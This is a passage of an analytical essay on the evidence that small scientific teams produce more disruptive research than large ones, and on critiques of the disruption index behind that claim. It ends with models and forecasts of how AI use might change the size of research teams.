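The patent result is much less secure. Patent records began marking which citations came from examiners in 2001. Wu and colleagues used only applicants' citations, about half of the total, because examiners tend to cite competing technologies rather than those the inventor built on. In the supplement to an earlier version, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, they also tried examiners' citations for 2009 and found that disruption rose with team size. Funk and Owen-Smith had also found a tiny positive correlation (r = 0.02) among the 9,747 most cited US patents from 1976 to 2010, when the records mostly did not separate the two sources. There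 is a reasonable case for preferring applicants' citations, but a result whose sign depends on that choice is weak evidence.

The software result is weaker still. A project "cites" another when one of its core members copied the other's code while working on it. Only 26,900 of the 16 million projects collected were in the citation network, with about four links each. About 69% of these had the maximum score of 1, so the index could hardly distinguish among most projects. The finding that small teams disrupt and large teams develop is mainly about journal articles.

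### The same people in different teams

Large teams may attract different people or take on different work than small ones. A particle accelerator needs hundreds of physicists, who are unlikely to write the same kind of paper as a theorist working alone. Wu and colleagues made several comparisons to account for these differences.

The decline appeared in every period and in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences that the database leaves out. Wu and colleagues matched papers with their arXiv versions and adjusted for the number of figures to separate theory from experiment, since experimental papers tend to have more figures. Most of the gap remained, and it also appeared among review articles, which mostly summarise other people's findings. Perhaps team size affects even that kind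 of writing, or the index partly reflects how larger teams cite.

The most useful comparison is between papers by the same person, because it removes stable differences between people in ability or taste. Wu and colleagues made this comparison using author fixed effects and the records of 38 million scholars, adjusting for publication year and field. They still found that disruption fell as team size increased.

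The 2017 version gives the size of this effect for 88,863 people with Google Scholar profiles:

| Comparison | Change in the index per extra team member |
|---|---|
| Across different people | −0.00027 |
| Within the same person | −0.00018 |
| Within the same person, adjusting for topic | −0.00017 |

The topic adjustment used software that placed each title and abstract in a 100-dimensional space according to its wording. About two thirds of the original slope remained when each person was compared with themselves.

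At least on this scale, moving from solo work to a team of ten goes with a shift about as large as the one between original research and a review of it. With nine extra co-authors, the same person's score would fall by only about 0.0016, while the average review article and the average original paper it reviews differ by only 0.0017.

The 2017 models did not adjust for publication year. Teams grew over the decades while average disruption scores fell, so a scientist's later papers would tend to have more authors and lower scores even if neither caused the other. The published version corrects this problem, but it can't account for people choosing different projects for different teams. A biologist might pursue an odd hunch alone and join 11 colleagues for a survey of known genes, and the two papers could still have similar wording. Wu and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their topic adjustment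 might miss such differences. Their published conclusion, that most of the gap appears to be a consequence of team size itself, is stronger than these comparisons can support.

Huang and Xie argue that the disruption index penalises larger teams for citing more references, but Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defend the original result in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*.

### Older sources and later recognition

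Solo authors and small teams also draw on older and less popular literature. Wu and colleagues measured the average age of each paper's references and how often other papers had cited them, and found that references became steadily newer and more popular as teams grew. The difference in age is modest. On the curve they fitted to articles from 2010, a ten-author paper's references were about 15% younger than a solo author's.

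Small teams tend to get recognition later. The Sleeping Beauty index is high when a paper gets little attention for years and then a burst of citations. On average, papers by one or two authors ranked twice as high on it as papers by ten. This makes sense if large teams work on problems that many other researchers are already working on, because those researchers can use the results at once.

In the 2017 analysis, more disruptive papers had fewer citations than others over the first five or ten years, but more over 20 years or longer. They were also more likely to end up among the least cited. A funder who judged research by its citations after five years would therefore see most of the failures but few of the eventual successes.

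Wu and colleagues suggest that neglected work by small teams later becomes the basis for successes by large ones. They identified 2,640 highly cited papers by up to three authors that had long been neglected. As these papers aged, the share of their citations that came from larger teams rose steadily. But teams of more than three wrote about 9% of papers in 1954 and 63% in 2014, so that share would rise for almost any old paper. To show that large teams are especially drawn to these discoveries, the researchers would need to compare the neglected papers with others of the same age.

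### Novel combinations peak in mid-sized teams

Disruption depends on how other people use a paper after publication, while novelty, as commonly defined in this literature, depends on what the authors combined when they wrote it. A standard measure of novelty is how rarely other papers cite the same pairs of journals together. A paper that cites both a journal of fluid mechanics and one on medieval trade would score as highly novel, even if nobody ever used its results.

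Wu and colleagues found that novelty rose slowly until teams had about ten members, then dropped sharply, below the level of a solo author. In the 2017 version, novelty peaked at eight members and fell to a third of the solo level by 20. A team of six would therefore tend to produce more novel but less disruptive work than a solo author. The rise in novelty fits the burden-of-knowledge account. The 2019 study is often summarized as "small teams are more creative", which is wrong if "creative" means novel, one reasonable meaning of the word.

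### Flat and hierarchical teams

Two teams of the same size can divide their work very differently. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used 89,575 statements in which authors described who did what to classify authors as leaders or supporters. Leaders did things like conceiving, designing or supervising the research or writing the paper, while supporters only did things like running experiments or commenting on drafts. The L ratio is the share of authors who are leaders. A six-author team with two leaders has an L ratio of 0.33, and a team in which everybody leads has a ratio of 1.

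Flatter teams, those with higher L ratios, produced more novel and more disruptive papers. Their papers had fewer citations in the first ten years but more after 20. Supporting authors published more when they worked in flat teams, while leaders published more in hierarchical ones, which may be one reason hierarchies persist. Flatness was still linked to disruption when comparing the same person's work in teams of the same size but different structure. Since larger teams usually have lower L ratios, some of the advantage of small teams may come from their flatness. Xu and colleagues say the causes remain unclear.

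Most of this evidence uses roles that a machine-learning model inferred for 16.4 million papers that lacked contribution statements. The model's L ratios correlated at 0.66 with the real ones, which makes them useful but far from exact. The model also relied partly on authors' past publications and citations, so some of its "flat" teams may just be groups of people with similar records.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Large*, applied the same definition of leadership to 150,817 papers in the PLOS journals and PNAS. They called a team "tall" if fewer than half of its authors led. Tall teams wrote 45% of the papers from China, 40% from South Korea and 36% from Japan, compared with 20% from the United States. Larger teams explain little of this difference. The average L ratio (the share of authors who led) was 0.20 lower in the three East Asian countries than elsewhere, and still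 0.17 lower after adjustment for team size.

Liu and colleagues consider two explanations, a culture that accepts unequal power and national funders that support taller teams. Their estimates imply that culture could account for 0.13 of the adjusted gap of 0.17, and funding for 0.15. Together these come to 0.28, more than the whole gap, so the two explanations must overlap, and a comparison of 15 countries is too small to separate them. The study did not measure disruption, so the suggestion that tall teams limit disruptive work in East Asia is an extrapolation from the work of Xu and colleagues.

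There are two reasons to doubt that extrapolation. First, Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues, which counted as leaders only the people who conceived and designed the research, and found that flatter teams may disrupt less. Sharing supervision and writing may therefore have a different effect from involving everyone in the design. Second, the measurements conflict. Xu and colleagues report an average L ratio of 0.43 for *PLOS ONE* and 0.45 for PNAS, while Liu and colleagues, whose sample comes largely from the same journals, find that half of papers outside East Asia score above 0.75. Both can't be right about how flat the typical team is, and the difference probably comes from how each group inferred roles from the wording of the statements.

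Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou take the structural argument further in a preprint. According to the blog post *Small teams disrupt?* (2026), they argue that disruptive work depends on the structure of a collaboration, not the number of authors.

### Teams spread across cities

Larger teams can also be harder to keep in one place. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, compared teams in a single city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. They measured how often a work had a disruption score above zero:

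| | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| All in one city | 28% | 67% |
| More than 600 km apart | 22% | 55% |
| One city, after adjustment | 20.4% | 58.2% |
| Several cities, after adjustment | 19.5% | 56.5% |

The adjusted figures control for team size, field, period, experience, the mix of disciplines, how closely the members' networks overlap, and who the authors are. They include remote teams at any distance, so the adjusted gap is not strictly comparable with the raw one. Even so, most of the raw gap seems to come from who works remotely and what they work on. The remaining relative penalty of 3% or 4% is too small for distance to be a major reason why large teams disrupt less.

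Among 21,373 scientists who had worked in both kinds of team, the chance of helping to conceive the research fell from 63% in local teams to 51% in remote ones, while the chance of performing experiments hardly changed. In remote teams, the most cited and least cited members were also especially unlikely to develop the idea together. These results fit the view that people can easily send each other data but need to talk at length about a half-formed idea.

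### Why might small teams disrupt more?

A large team has salaries to pay and equipment to run, so it needs a steady supply of grants and publishable results. The University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* quotes James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, comparing the output of big teams to "blockbuster sequels". Small teams have less to lose. Evans also told Physics World that small teams can't compete with large ones at building on previous work, which pushes them toward ideas that don't fit current trends.

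The 2017 version comes closest to a test by comparing funded and unfunded research across 4.9 million papers from 2008 to 2012. Small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams, and much less disruptive than unfunded small teams publishing in the same journals and years. Having few members is apparently not enough. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, applicants may write safe proposals to please them, or a team may feel bound to a plan after better ideas have turned up. In each case, the small-team advantage would depend on freedom from a funder's expectations, so a funder that broke up its large teams without changing how it chose projects might gain very little.

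**Consensus.** Evans argues that clashes within large teams reduce the number of ideas and steer members toward what they have in common. Wu and colleagues cite research on other kinds of groups, which found that people in larger groups came up with fewer ideas and tended to neutralise each other's viewpoints. The same is plausible in science, but none of the citation studies observed how research teams chose their ideas. The results on flat teams count somewhat against a simple version of the argument. If the main problem were getting many people to agree, teams with more leaders should be more cautious, but Xu and colleagues found the opposite. The finding by Zhao and colleagues fits the argument better.

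Wu and colleagues showed that small teams cite older and more obscure work, and reading such work may be why they disrupt more. But the citations may instead result from the choice of problem, since someone who has already decided to pursue an unfashionable problem will have to cite unfashionable papers. A better test would compare small and large teams that use equally old and obscure sources, and check how much of the disruption gap remains.

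The kind of idea may also determine the size of the team. A strange idea attracts few collaborators and little money, so the person who has it works alone or with a friend, while an obviously promising idea attracts both. Small teams would then produce most of the disruptive work even if their size had no effect on the result. Comparing papers by the same author doesn't remove this problem, since one person can have both kinds of idea. Separating the effect of team size from the effect of the idea would require something outside the researchers' control, such as a funder capping team size for a random half of its approved projects.

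## Is the small-team advantage real, or does the index create it?

Several researchers doubt that small teams produce more disruptive work. A paper's disruption score depends partly on how many earlier works it cites, and larger teams often write papers with longer reference lists. Small teams could therefore score higher even if their work were no more disruptive.

### How a longer list lowers the score

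Suppose the paper in the earlier example, which scores 0.1, had the same content but cited a few more earlier works. Two of the 6 papers that cite it but none of its original references also cite one of the added works, so they move from N_F to N_B. Another 20 papers cite the added works but not the paper itself, which raises N_R from 10 to 30.

| | Shorter list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| N_F (cite only the paper) | 6 | 4 |
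| N_B (cite the paper and a reference) | 4 | 6 |
| N_R (cite only a reference) | 10 | 30 |
| Disruption index | 2/20 = 0.1 | −2/40 = −0.05 |

The paper now counts as developmental, although its findings are the same. Its score turned negative because citing papers moved from N_F to N_B. The rise in N_R only pulled the score toward zero.

Huang and Xie found this pattern in 47 million papers. The average index fell steeply as reference lists grew to about 30, turning negative at around 11 references, and stayed close to zero for longer lists. They also shuffled the citations at random, while roughly preserving how many each paper gave and received. The average still fell by 0.0141 as lists grew, compared with 0.0165 in the real data. Shuffling removes any real disruption, so a good part of the fall can occur without any difference in the research itself. However, papers in the shuffled network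 almost never cite both a paper and its predecessors, so the scores approach zero from above and never turn negative. Because of this difference, the comparison doesn't show that 85% of the real fall is an error.

A change at the journal PNAS gives cleaner evidence that longer reference lists pull scores toward zero. In 2011 it began offering a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus, with the same review process as its ordinary articles. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, compared 18,644 articles in the two formats. The two groups had similar citation counts and team sizes, but the long articles averaged 57 references and the ordinary ones 41. The long articles' scores were slightly closer to zero, and the difference in references accounted for the whole gap.

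Reference lists have also grown. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. The number of papers rises every year too, so the total number of citations grows by about 5% a year and doubles roughly every 14 years. Petersen and colleagues call this growth citation inflation. It raises N_R for newer papers, which pushes their scores toward zero. In a simulated literature, the average index declined for as long as reference lists kept growing, then began to rise when the researchers held the lists at a fixed length.

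Teams grew over the same decades, so pooling old and new papers can make citation inflation look like an effect of team size. Lin, Frey and Wu, for example, contrasted Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, which scores 0.96, with the 2001 paper on the human genome, which scores −0.017. The first has two authors and 6 references, while the second has more than 200 authors and 452 references. But citation inflation can't fully explain the 2019 finding, because larger teams were also less disruptive within each period.

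The objection about reference lists also needs larger teams to cite more within the same period, and they often don't. These are the average numbers of references in Huang and Xie's data:

| Decade | One author | Four authors | Ten or more authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 20.6 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1980s | 24.7 | 20.1 | 22.3 |
| 1990s | 28.0 | 24.0 | 27.9 |
| 2000s | 32.9 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| 2010s | 35.8 | 34.7 | 43.1 |

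On average, solo authors cited more references than teams of four in every decade, and more than teams of ten or more until the 1990s. These averages can mislead because many solo papers have very short reference lists and some have very long ones, and the index is most sensitive when lists are short. The bias is real, but it probably comes mostly from papers with few references, which also have the least reliable records.

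### Records with no references at all

If a database lists no references for a paper, nobody can cite the paper together with its references. N_B and N_R are then zero, so the index is exactly 1 once anyone cites the paper. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that 8.9 million of 39.9 million papers had this maximum score, and 97% of those had no recorded references. Of 2.9 million patents, 142,362 had the maximum score, and 78% of those had no recorded references. When the researchers looked up 100 of these papers and 100 of these patents, they found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work.

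Holst and colleagues tested a 2023 claim by Park, Leahey and Funk that science and technology had become less disruptive over the decades; they did not study team size. Missing references are more common in older records, and removing the affected records made the decline disappear for papers and shrink for patents.

*Nature* published a version of the critique in August 2026, and the two sides still disagree. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, says there is no convincing evidence of a decline. INSEAD, Park's business school, says the decline survives in the critics' own data and model. It also says one in five works in the critics' sample is an editorial, obituary, book review or children's book rather than research.

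The same records could distort comparisons of team size, since editorials and book reviews usually have one author. In Wu and colleagues' 2017 figures, a ten-author paper scored only about 0.0024 below a solo one. Each false record scores 1 when it should score about 0, so these records could produce the whole gap if they were only a quarter of a percentage point more common among solo papers.

However, when Huang and Xie left out papers with fewer than five references, the standard index still fell as teams grew, so those papers don't explain the basic pattern.

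### A small effect that changes sign

Petersen and colleagues tried to correct for both citation inflation and poor records. They took 7.8 million papers published in 1,000 journals between 1995 and 2015, and dropped any with fewer than ten references. They compared each paper with others from the same journal and year, and adjusted for its references and citations. They counted only citations from the first five years.

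With these adjustments, the index rose slightly with team size from three authors upward. Papers with 25 authors scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than papers with two, a difference that Petersen and colleagues consider too small to guide policy. They also object to the 2019 study's use of percentiles. Because scores are tightly clustered, a slight difference in the index can produce a fall of 70 percentile points.

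Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that a five-year citation window is too short. Using that window and the same model, they also found that disruption rose with team size. They then looked at papers from six years, counting citations up to 2020, which gave windows of 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 25 years. The slope turned negative at ten years and stayed negative for longer windows. Papers from different years may differ in other ways, so they also followed 676,831 papers from 2005 over a short and a long window and got the same result.

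Their explanation is that small teams' papers take longer to get noticed. A paper with two citations after five years will score close to zero if hundreds of other papers have cited its references, even if neither of the papers citing it also cites those references. It can get a high score only after more papers cite it.

But a short window alone doesn't hide the small-team advantage. Huang and Xie calculated the standard index for papers published before 1990, without adjusting for citations or references, and found that it fell with team size in every window they used, from 2 to 30 years. The five-year window therefore seems to change the sign only in combination with other choices, such as the adjustments that Petersen and colleagues made.

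### Trying every combination

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested these choices together by running 320 models, one for each combination of the disputed options, on the same 108,322 papers. The papers were published from 2000 to 2005, and each had at least ten references, all of them in the database. About 95% were in the natural sciences or medicine.

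The approach of the 2019 study gave a change of −0.024 standard deviations per additional author, and that of Petersen and colleagues gave +0.006. The two sides would therefore disagree even if they used identical data. Across all 320 models, 222 estimates were negative and statistically significant, 38 were positive and significant, and 60 were not significant. Some choices mattered much more than others:

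| Choice | Average change in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Compare each author only with themselves | −0.0075 |
| Adjust for citations | +0.0049 |
| Adjust for reference count | +0.0013 |
| Count a paper in N_B only if it cites at least five of the references | +0.0077 |
| Use all citations to 2023, not just the first five years | +0.0017 |

Adjusting for reference count made little difference, which counts against the idea that long reference lists create most of the small-team advantage. But the sample left out papers with fewer than ten references, where the index falls fastest. Longer windows also raised the estimate slightly on average, the opposite of what Lin, Li and Wu found. The window's effect evidently depends on the papers and the other adjustments.

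Leibel and Bornmann then kept the 60 models they considered most defensible. These compared papers by the same author, adjusted for citations, and used windows of at least ten years. Of the 60 estimates, 58 were negative and significant, and the average was −0.0091 standard deviations per additional author. At that rate, a seven-author paper scores about 5% of a standard deviation below a two-author paper, while the gap between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile for disruption is about 30%. The estimate closest to zero, which used the original index with a ten-year window, showed no effect.

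The case for adjusting for citations is weaker than Leibel and Bornmann suggest. They treat citations as a confounder, something that influences both team size and disruption. But a paper is cited after it is written, so its citations can't affect how many authors it has. Team size can affect citations, because more authors have more colleagues and more chances to promote the work. Adjusting for citations therefore shows whether a large team's paper is less disruptive than an equally cited paper by a small team, but not whether large teams' papers are less disruptive overall.

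Reference counts raise a similar problem. Jorge Hirsch's 2005 paper introducing the h-index, a popular measure of a researcher's publications, cited only six earlier works and started a line of research. Someone with a new idea may not have much to cite, so a short reference list can be a sign of disruption. Adjusting for the length of the list then removes some of what the index is supposed to measure. Leibel and Bornmann leave open whether to adjust for reference counts, and do so in half of their 60 models.

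### Making the lists equally long

Huang and Xie tried to remove the bias by randomly deleting references from papers with two or more authors until each team size had the same mix of short and long reference lists as solo papers. When they recalculated the standard index, it now rose with team size at every window from 2 to 30 years, and also when the window had no limit.

The deletions may have produced part of this reversal, because deleting references raises the index and only team papers lost references. The reversal may therefore be weaker evidence against the small-team advantage than it looks.

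Suppose a team's paper has 30 references and builds mainly on one famous work. If the researchers delete ten references at random, they remove the famous work a third of the time. Later papers that cited both may then appear to cite the team's paper without its predecessors. A solo paper that had 20 references from the start always keeps its main predecessor. Huang and Xie warn that their procedure changes both the number of references and which ones remain, and they present it as a diagnosis rather than proof of cause and effect. Deleting the same share of references from solo papers would show how much the procedure itself raises scores.

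Lin, Yang and Wu used 9.4 million journal articles to compare papers with the same number of references, looking separately at those with 20, 30 and 40. In each case, teams were more likely than solo authors to write papers in the lowest 5% of the index, especially teams of ten or more.

This supports the claim that large teams write more of the strongly developmental papers, but citation counts could explain part of the difference. A rarely cited paper usually scores close to zero because N_R is so much larger than N_F and N_B. Only well-cited papers can easily reach either extreme, and larger teams get more citations. Larger teams could therefore write more of the lowest-scoring papers even if people citing their work ignored its predecessors just as often as people citing smaller teams' work did. Lin, Yang and Wu report no adjustment for citations, and they don't say whether large teams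 also wrote fewer of the highest-scoring papers at each list length.

They also found no consistent relationship between the standard index and reference count among papers with the same number of authors, whereas Huang and Xie found that the index falls steeply as reference count rises. The two groups used different samples, and most of the fall Huang and Xie found occurs among papers with fewer than 30 references. This may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

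### One reference at a time

Huang and Xie also proposed the one-reference disruption index. It scores a paper as if it had cited only one reference, repeats this for 30 references drawn at random from the paper's list, and averages the scores. A longer reference list therefore doesn't automatically lower the score by adding papers to N_R.

On this measure, larger teams are more disruptive. The average rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors, with increases in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. The size of the increase is unclear, because the supplement to the same paper reports only 0.019, about a third as much.

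A more serious problem is that the new score depends heavily on citations. Consider a reference with 1,000 citations, and suppose that 80% of the people who cite a paper don't cite this reference:

| Citations to the paper | N_F | N_B | N_R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 998 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 980 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 800 | 0.33 |

The three papers displace the reference equally often among their own readers, but their scores are very different. The standard index also depends on the number of citations, but there more citations can push a paper's score toward either extreme. One-reference scores are usually positive, so more citations mostly raise them.

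Larger teams' papers get more citations, which could produce the new result. Suppose the reference has 100 citations, a solo paper has 20 and a team's paper has 40, and 80% of each paper's citers again ignore the reference. The solo paper scores 0.10 and the team's paper 0.18. That gap is larger than the reported rise from 0.19 to 0.25, even though the two papers displace the reference equally well. The first thing to check is whether the rise remains among equally cited papers, which Huang and Xie don't report.

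Their main argument for the new measure is that it identifies celebrated research. For each of six collections of celebrated papers, including Nobel Prize winners and milestones chosen by physics journals, they calculated how often a randomly chosen paper from the collection would outscore a randomly chosen ordinary one. The rate was 94% to 98% with the new measure, while with the standard index it ranged from 79% for Turing Award papers down to 26% for the journal *Science*'s breakthroughs of the year.

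Celebrated papers tend to have many citations, so a measure that rewards citations should do well on this test whether or not it captures disruption. Huang and Xie found that reference count alone could not identify the celebrated papers, but they did not try citation count. Lin, Yang and Wu compared 511 Nobel papers with ordinary ones. The standard index ranked the Nobel paper higher 78% of the time, and the new measure did so 97% of the time. Ignoring the minus sign on the standard index raised its figure to 89%, so more than half of the new measure's advantage can come from discarding the distinction between disruptive and developmental work.

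The new measure can rarely score an important paper as developmental. A paper gets a negative score against a reference only if more than half of the paper's citers also cite that reference, so the reference needs more than half as many citations as the paper. Most of a famous paper's references have far fewer. The 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues on Bose–Einstein condensation scores −0.59 against its most important predecessor, which had reported the same state in another gas a little earlier, but +0.89 and +0.96 against two little-cited papers on trapping atoms. The measure weights all references equally, so the paper's average is +0.61, compared with −0.55 on the standard index. Of the 107 Nobel papers with negative scores on the standard index, 106 have positive scores on the new measure.

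Equal weighting may also reverse the bias that the new measure was meant to remove. If longer reference lists mostly add obscure references, each adds a score close to 1 and raises the average. Lin, Yang and Wu found that one-reference scores rise with list length among papers with the same number of authors. Huang and Xie acknowledge the association but suggest that longer lists may reflect different kinds of relationships with earlier work. They also define a version that gives more weight to well-cited references, which should do better on papers like Davis and colleagues', but they report no results for it.

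A smaller study, *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature* (2025), is consistent with these objections. In it, larger teams mostly score slightly lower on the standard index but higher on a measure of "disruptive impact". Whether large teams score higher seems to depend on how much weight a measure gives to impact.

### What remains for papers

Reference lists probably don't explain all of the small-team advantage, but the advantage is tiny on average. Leibel and Bornmann's preferred estimate implies that the same person's papers would score about 0.08 standard deviations lower when written in a team of ten than when written alone, or about 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. Petersen and colleagues found an effect of similar size in the opposite direction. Neither result gives a funder much reason to prefer one team size over another.

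Averages matter less if the aim is to find the rare paper that redirects a field. In the 2019 study, 8.6% of solo papers were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers. That gap is much wider than the average effect suggests. If scores followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.08 standard deviations would only reduce a 5% share to about 4.2%. Small teams may really be different at the extreme, in a way the average doesn't show. But records with missing references also end up at this extreme, so this result most needs a recount using only research papers with complete reference lists, which none of the re-analyses has done.

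Including papers that nobody cites would narrow the gap somewhat. Studies of disruption leave them out, and in Huang and Xie's data they make up 39% of solo papers but only 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors. If the same shares held in the 2019 study, about 5.2% of all solo papers and 1.2% of all ten-author papers would be highly disruptive. Solo papers would then be about four times as likely as ten-author papers to be highly disruptive, instead of about six times.

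This debate relies on the disruption index, which Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject as a measure of innovation in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. Leibel and Bornmann, who use the index themselves, point out that it counts every citation as a sign that knowledge passed from one paper to another, when many citations are critical, rhetorical or routine. For example, an author may cite a textbook out of habit, which makes the paper they actually used look developmental. Better statistics can't fix that, but experts in a field could judge a sample of papers from teams of different sizes without seeing the author lists.

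### Patents and software

The dispute has been almost entirely about papers. Huang and Xie limit their conclusion to scientific publications, and Lin, Li and Wu leave patents and software out of their reply. Holst and colleagues re-examined patents, but only for changes over time. There seems to be no published re-analysis of the 2019 study's team-size results for patents or software.

For their patent result, Wu and colleagues started with 44.8 million citations that applicants had made in patents from 2002 to 2014, but their network contains only 23.9 million. It apparently includes only patents from 2002 onward, which would drop every citation to an older patent. A patent from 2002 would then have almost no references left and would get a high disruption score as soon as another patent cited it.

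The missing citations would probably favour small teams. They tend to cite older patents, so more of their references would be missing. Teams were also smaller in the early years of the data, when the most references would be missing. Comparing patents from the same year would correct for the change in team size over time, but not for small teams' tendency to cite older patents. A better test would restore the citations to older patents, then compare each inventor's patents across teams of different sizes.

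Software may have a more basic version of this problem. A project with no recorded borrowing from others automatically gets the maximum score once someone copies its code, so many of the 69% with that score may have no recorded predecessors. Only about 8,300 projects score below the maximum, and it is not known whether smaller teams would still score higher among those.

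## Has AI begun to change the size of human research teams?

Studies of papers published up to 2025 mostly find slightly smaller teams where researchers use AI, while a study of grant proposals finds larger ones. None of them shows that AI caused the difference.

AI could make research teams smaller or larger. A biologist who needs a statistical analysis can ask an AI model instead of recruiting a statistician, and the paper then has one fewer author. But if the analysis costs a tenth as much as before, the biologist may run many more experiments and hire people for the parts that AI can't do, such as handling samples. The net effect depends largely on how much more research people take on once it gets cheaper.

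### A model in which teams grow and then shrink

*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) combines the two effects. A laboratory has one leader and members who run the experiments, write the code and work out the proofs. Output rises with the amount of this work, but less than proportionally, because the leader's attention is limited. AI takes over a growing share of the members' tasks at a lower price, and the laboratory expands until further work would cost more than it is worth.

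The number of members is the amount of work multiplied by the share of it that people still do. Relative to a laboratory without AI, that is

members = (1 − s) × c^(−1/(1 − v)), where c = 1 − (1 − r) × s

Here *s* is the share of tasks that AI does, *r* is the price of an AI task relative to a human one, and *c* is the resulting cost of a unit of work. Output rises with the amount of work to the power *v*. With Fourie's benchmark values, *v* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1, the formula gives:

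| Tasks done by AI | Cost of a unit of work | Amount of work | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 17 | 4.2 |
| 93% | 0.16 | 93 | 6.5 |
| 98% | 0.12 | 209 | 4.2 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 316 | 0 |

Membership has at most one peak, whatever the values. It rises at first only if *r* is smaller than *v*, since otherwise AI saves too little money to pay for much growth. It falls later only if the share of tasks that require people is small enough, below 7.4% at the benchmark values. In a field where people must do 10% of the tasks, the laboratory grows to 6.4 times its original membership and stays there. A large decline requires AI to do almost all the tasks, since even when people must do only 5% of them, membership falls only from 6.5 to 6.2 times the original after the peak.

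The model generously assumes that a laboratory can expand for as long as the extra research is worth its cost, and that the value of research doesn't fall as other laboratories expand too. The growth before the peak depends on these assumptions, under which the laboratory in the table does 93 times as much work by the time it peaks. Many real laboratories have a fixed grant. If spending can't rise, membership falls from the start, to 0.91 of its original level when AI does half the tasks and 0.43 when it does 93%.

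The model also covers everyone a leader employs, rather than the team behind a single paper. Fourie acknowledges that a laboratory could triple its staff by running three times as many projects with the same number of authors on each.

### A model of one fixed project

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) asks how many people would finish a given project fastest. The "bottleneck" consists of decisions that AI can't predict from what it already knows. People have to specify what they want in those decisions, and they also have to check and correct the output. In this model, better AI reduces the human work in a project, but the remaining human work still grows in proportion to the project's size.

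If *W* is the human work that remains, *n* is the number of people and *K* is the coordination time that each extra person adds, then

time to finish = W/n + K × n

and the fastest team has √(W/K) members. Liang assumes that *K* rises as AI improves, because people who produce more give their colleagues more to integrate. The values below are illustrative choices for a project of 5,000 units, not estimates from real teams:

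| Output speed with AI | Human work left (W) | Coordination per person (K) | Fastest team | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 times | 2,500 | 0.7 | 60 | 84 |
| 5 times | 1,000 | 1.0 | 32 | 63 |
| 10 times | 500 | 1.5 | 18 | 55 |

Most of the fall in team size comes from having less work to share out. If *K* had stayed at 0.5, the fastest team in the last row would still have only 32 people. The rest depends on the assumption that AI makes coordination harder. This is debatable, since AI can also explain one person's code to another or help merge their work. Automatic checks, such as software tests and formal proofs, would reduce *W* further.

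These teams are the fastest, but not the most productive per person. At the formula's minimum, everyone spends exactly half their time on coordination. A manager who cared about output per person would choose a smaller team in every row.

Teams shrink in Liang's model and at first grow in Fourie's mainly because Liang keeps the project the same size. A team of 100 would remain the fastest choice in the last row only if the project became 30 times as large. The two models' assumptions therefore differ less about AI than about how much extra research people would do with it.

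### A forecast for mathematics

Fourie expects team size to peak first in fields with little physical work. To rank 30 fields, he scored 120 abstracts from each, giving zero for theory, software or existing data and one for laboratory, field or clinical work. The field of algebra and number theory scored zero, as did theoretical computer science, so the dated forecast applies to those two. In mathematics, people working alone have already directed AI systems to results that might once have needed collaborators. In January 2026 such a system produced a formal proof resolving a problem posed by Paul Erdős, and by June a public list recorded dozens of open problems that AI had fully resolved.

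Fourie bases the date on AI's "time horizon" for software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. He converts the time horizon into the share of research tasks that AI can do. If the typical task takes seven hours, for example, AI needs a time horizon of about 70 hours to cover 91% of tasks, the median coverage at which team size peaks in his simulations. The median date for the peak is early 2027 if researchers adopt AI immediately. If adoption is delayed by six months to two years, the median is mid-2028, with a 90% interval from mid-2027 to mid-2029.

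That interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that both the model and the conversion from software to research are right. Finishing a task half the time also falls far short of the reliability needed to replace a colleague. Whether a peak occurs also depends on adoption. When Fourie assumes that researchers eventually hand over between 80% and 100% of the tasks that AI could do, a peak occurs in only half of the simulations.

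So far the data show no effect. Fourie tracked 2,279 heads of research groups across 36,186 preprints. If teams were still on the rising side of the peak, author counts should have grown faster among people whose work is less physical. Through December 2025 the estimate had the opposite sign, but it was well within the range of chance (0.19, with a standard error of 0.26). A provisional extension to June 2026 also showed no effect.

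Fourie argues that 2025 was too early to see a response. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, only 20% regularly used coding agents, and the surge in use had begun in late December 2025. Most papers that appeared in 2025 came from teams formed before then. The argument is reasonable, but it means the data through 2025 don't support the model either.

The jump in solo papers that Alsudais found on arXiv in 2026 fits the forecast poorly. If AI caused it, substitution already dominates for some researchers, well before the near-complete automation that the model requires for this.

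### Four studies of AI and team size

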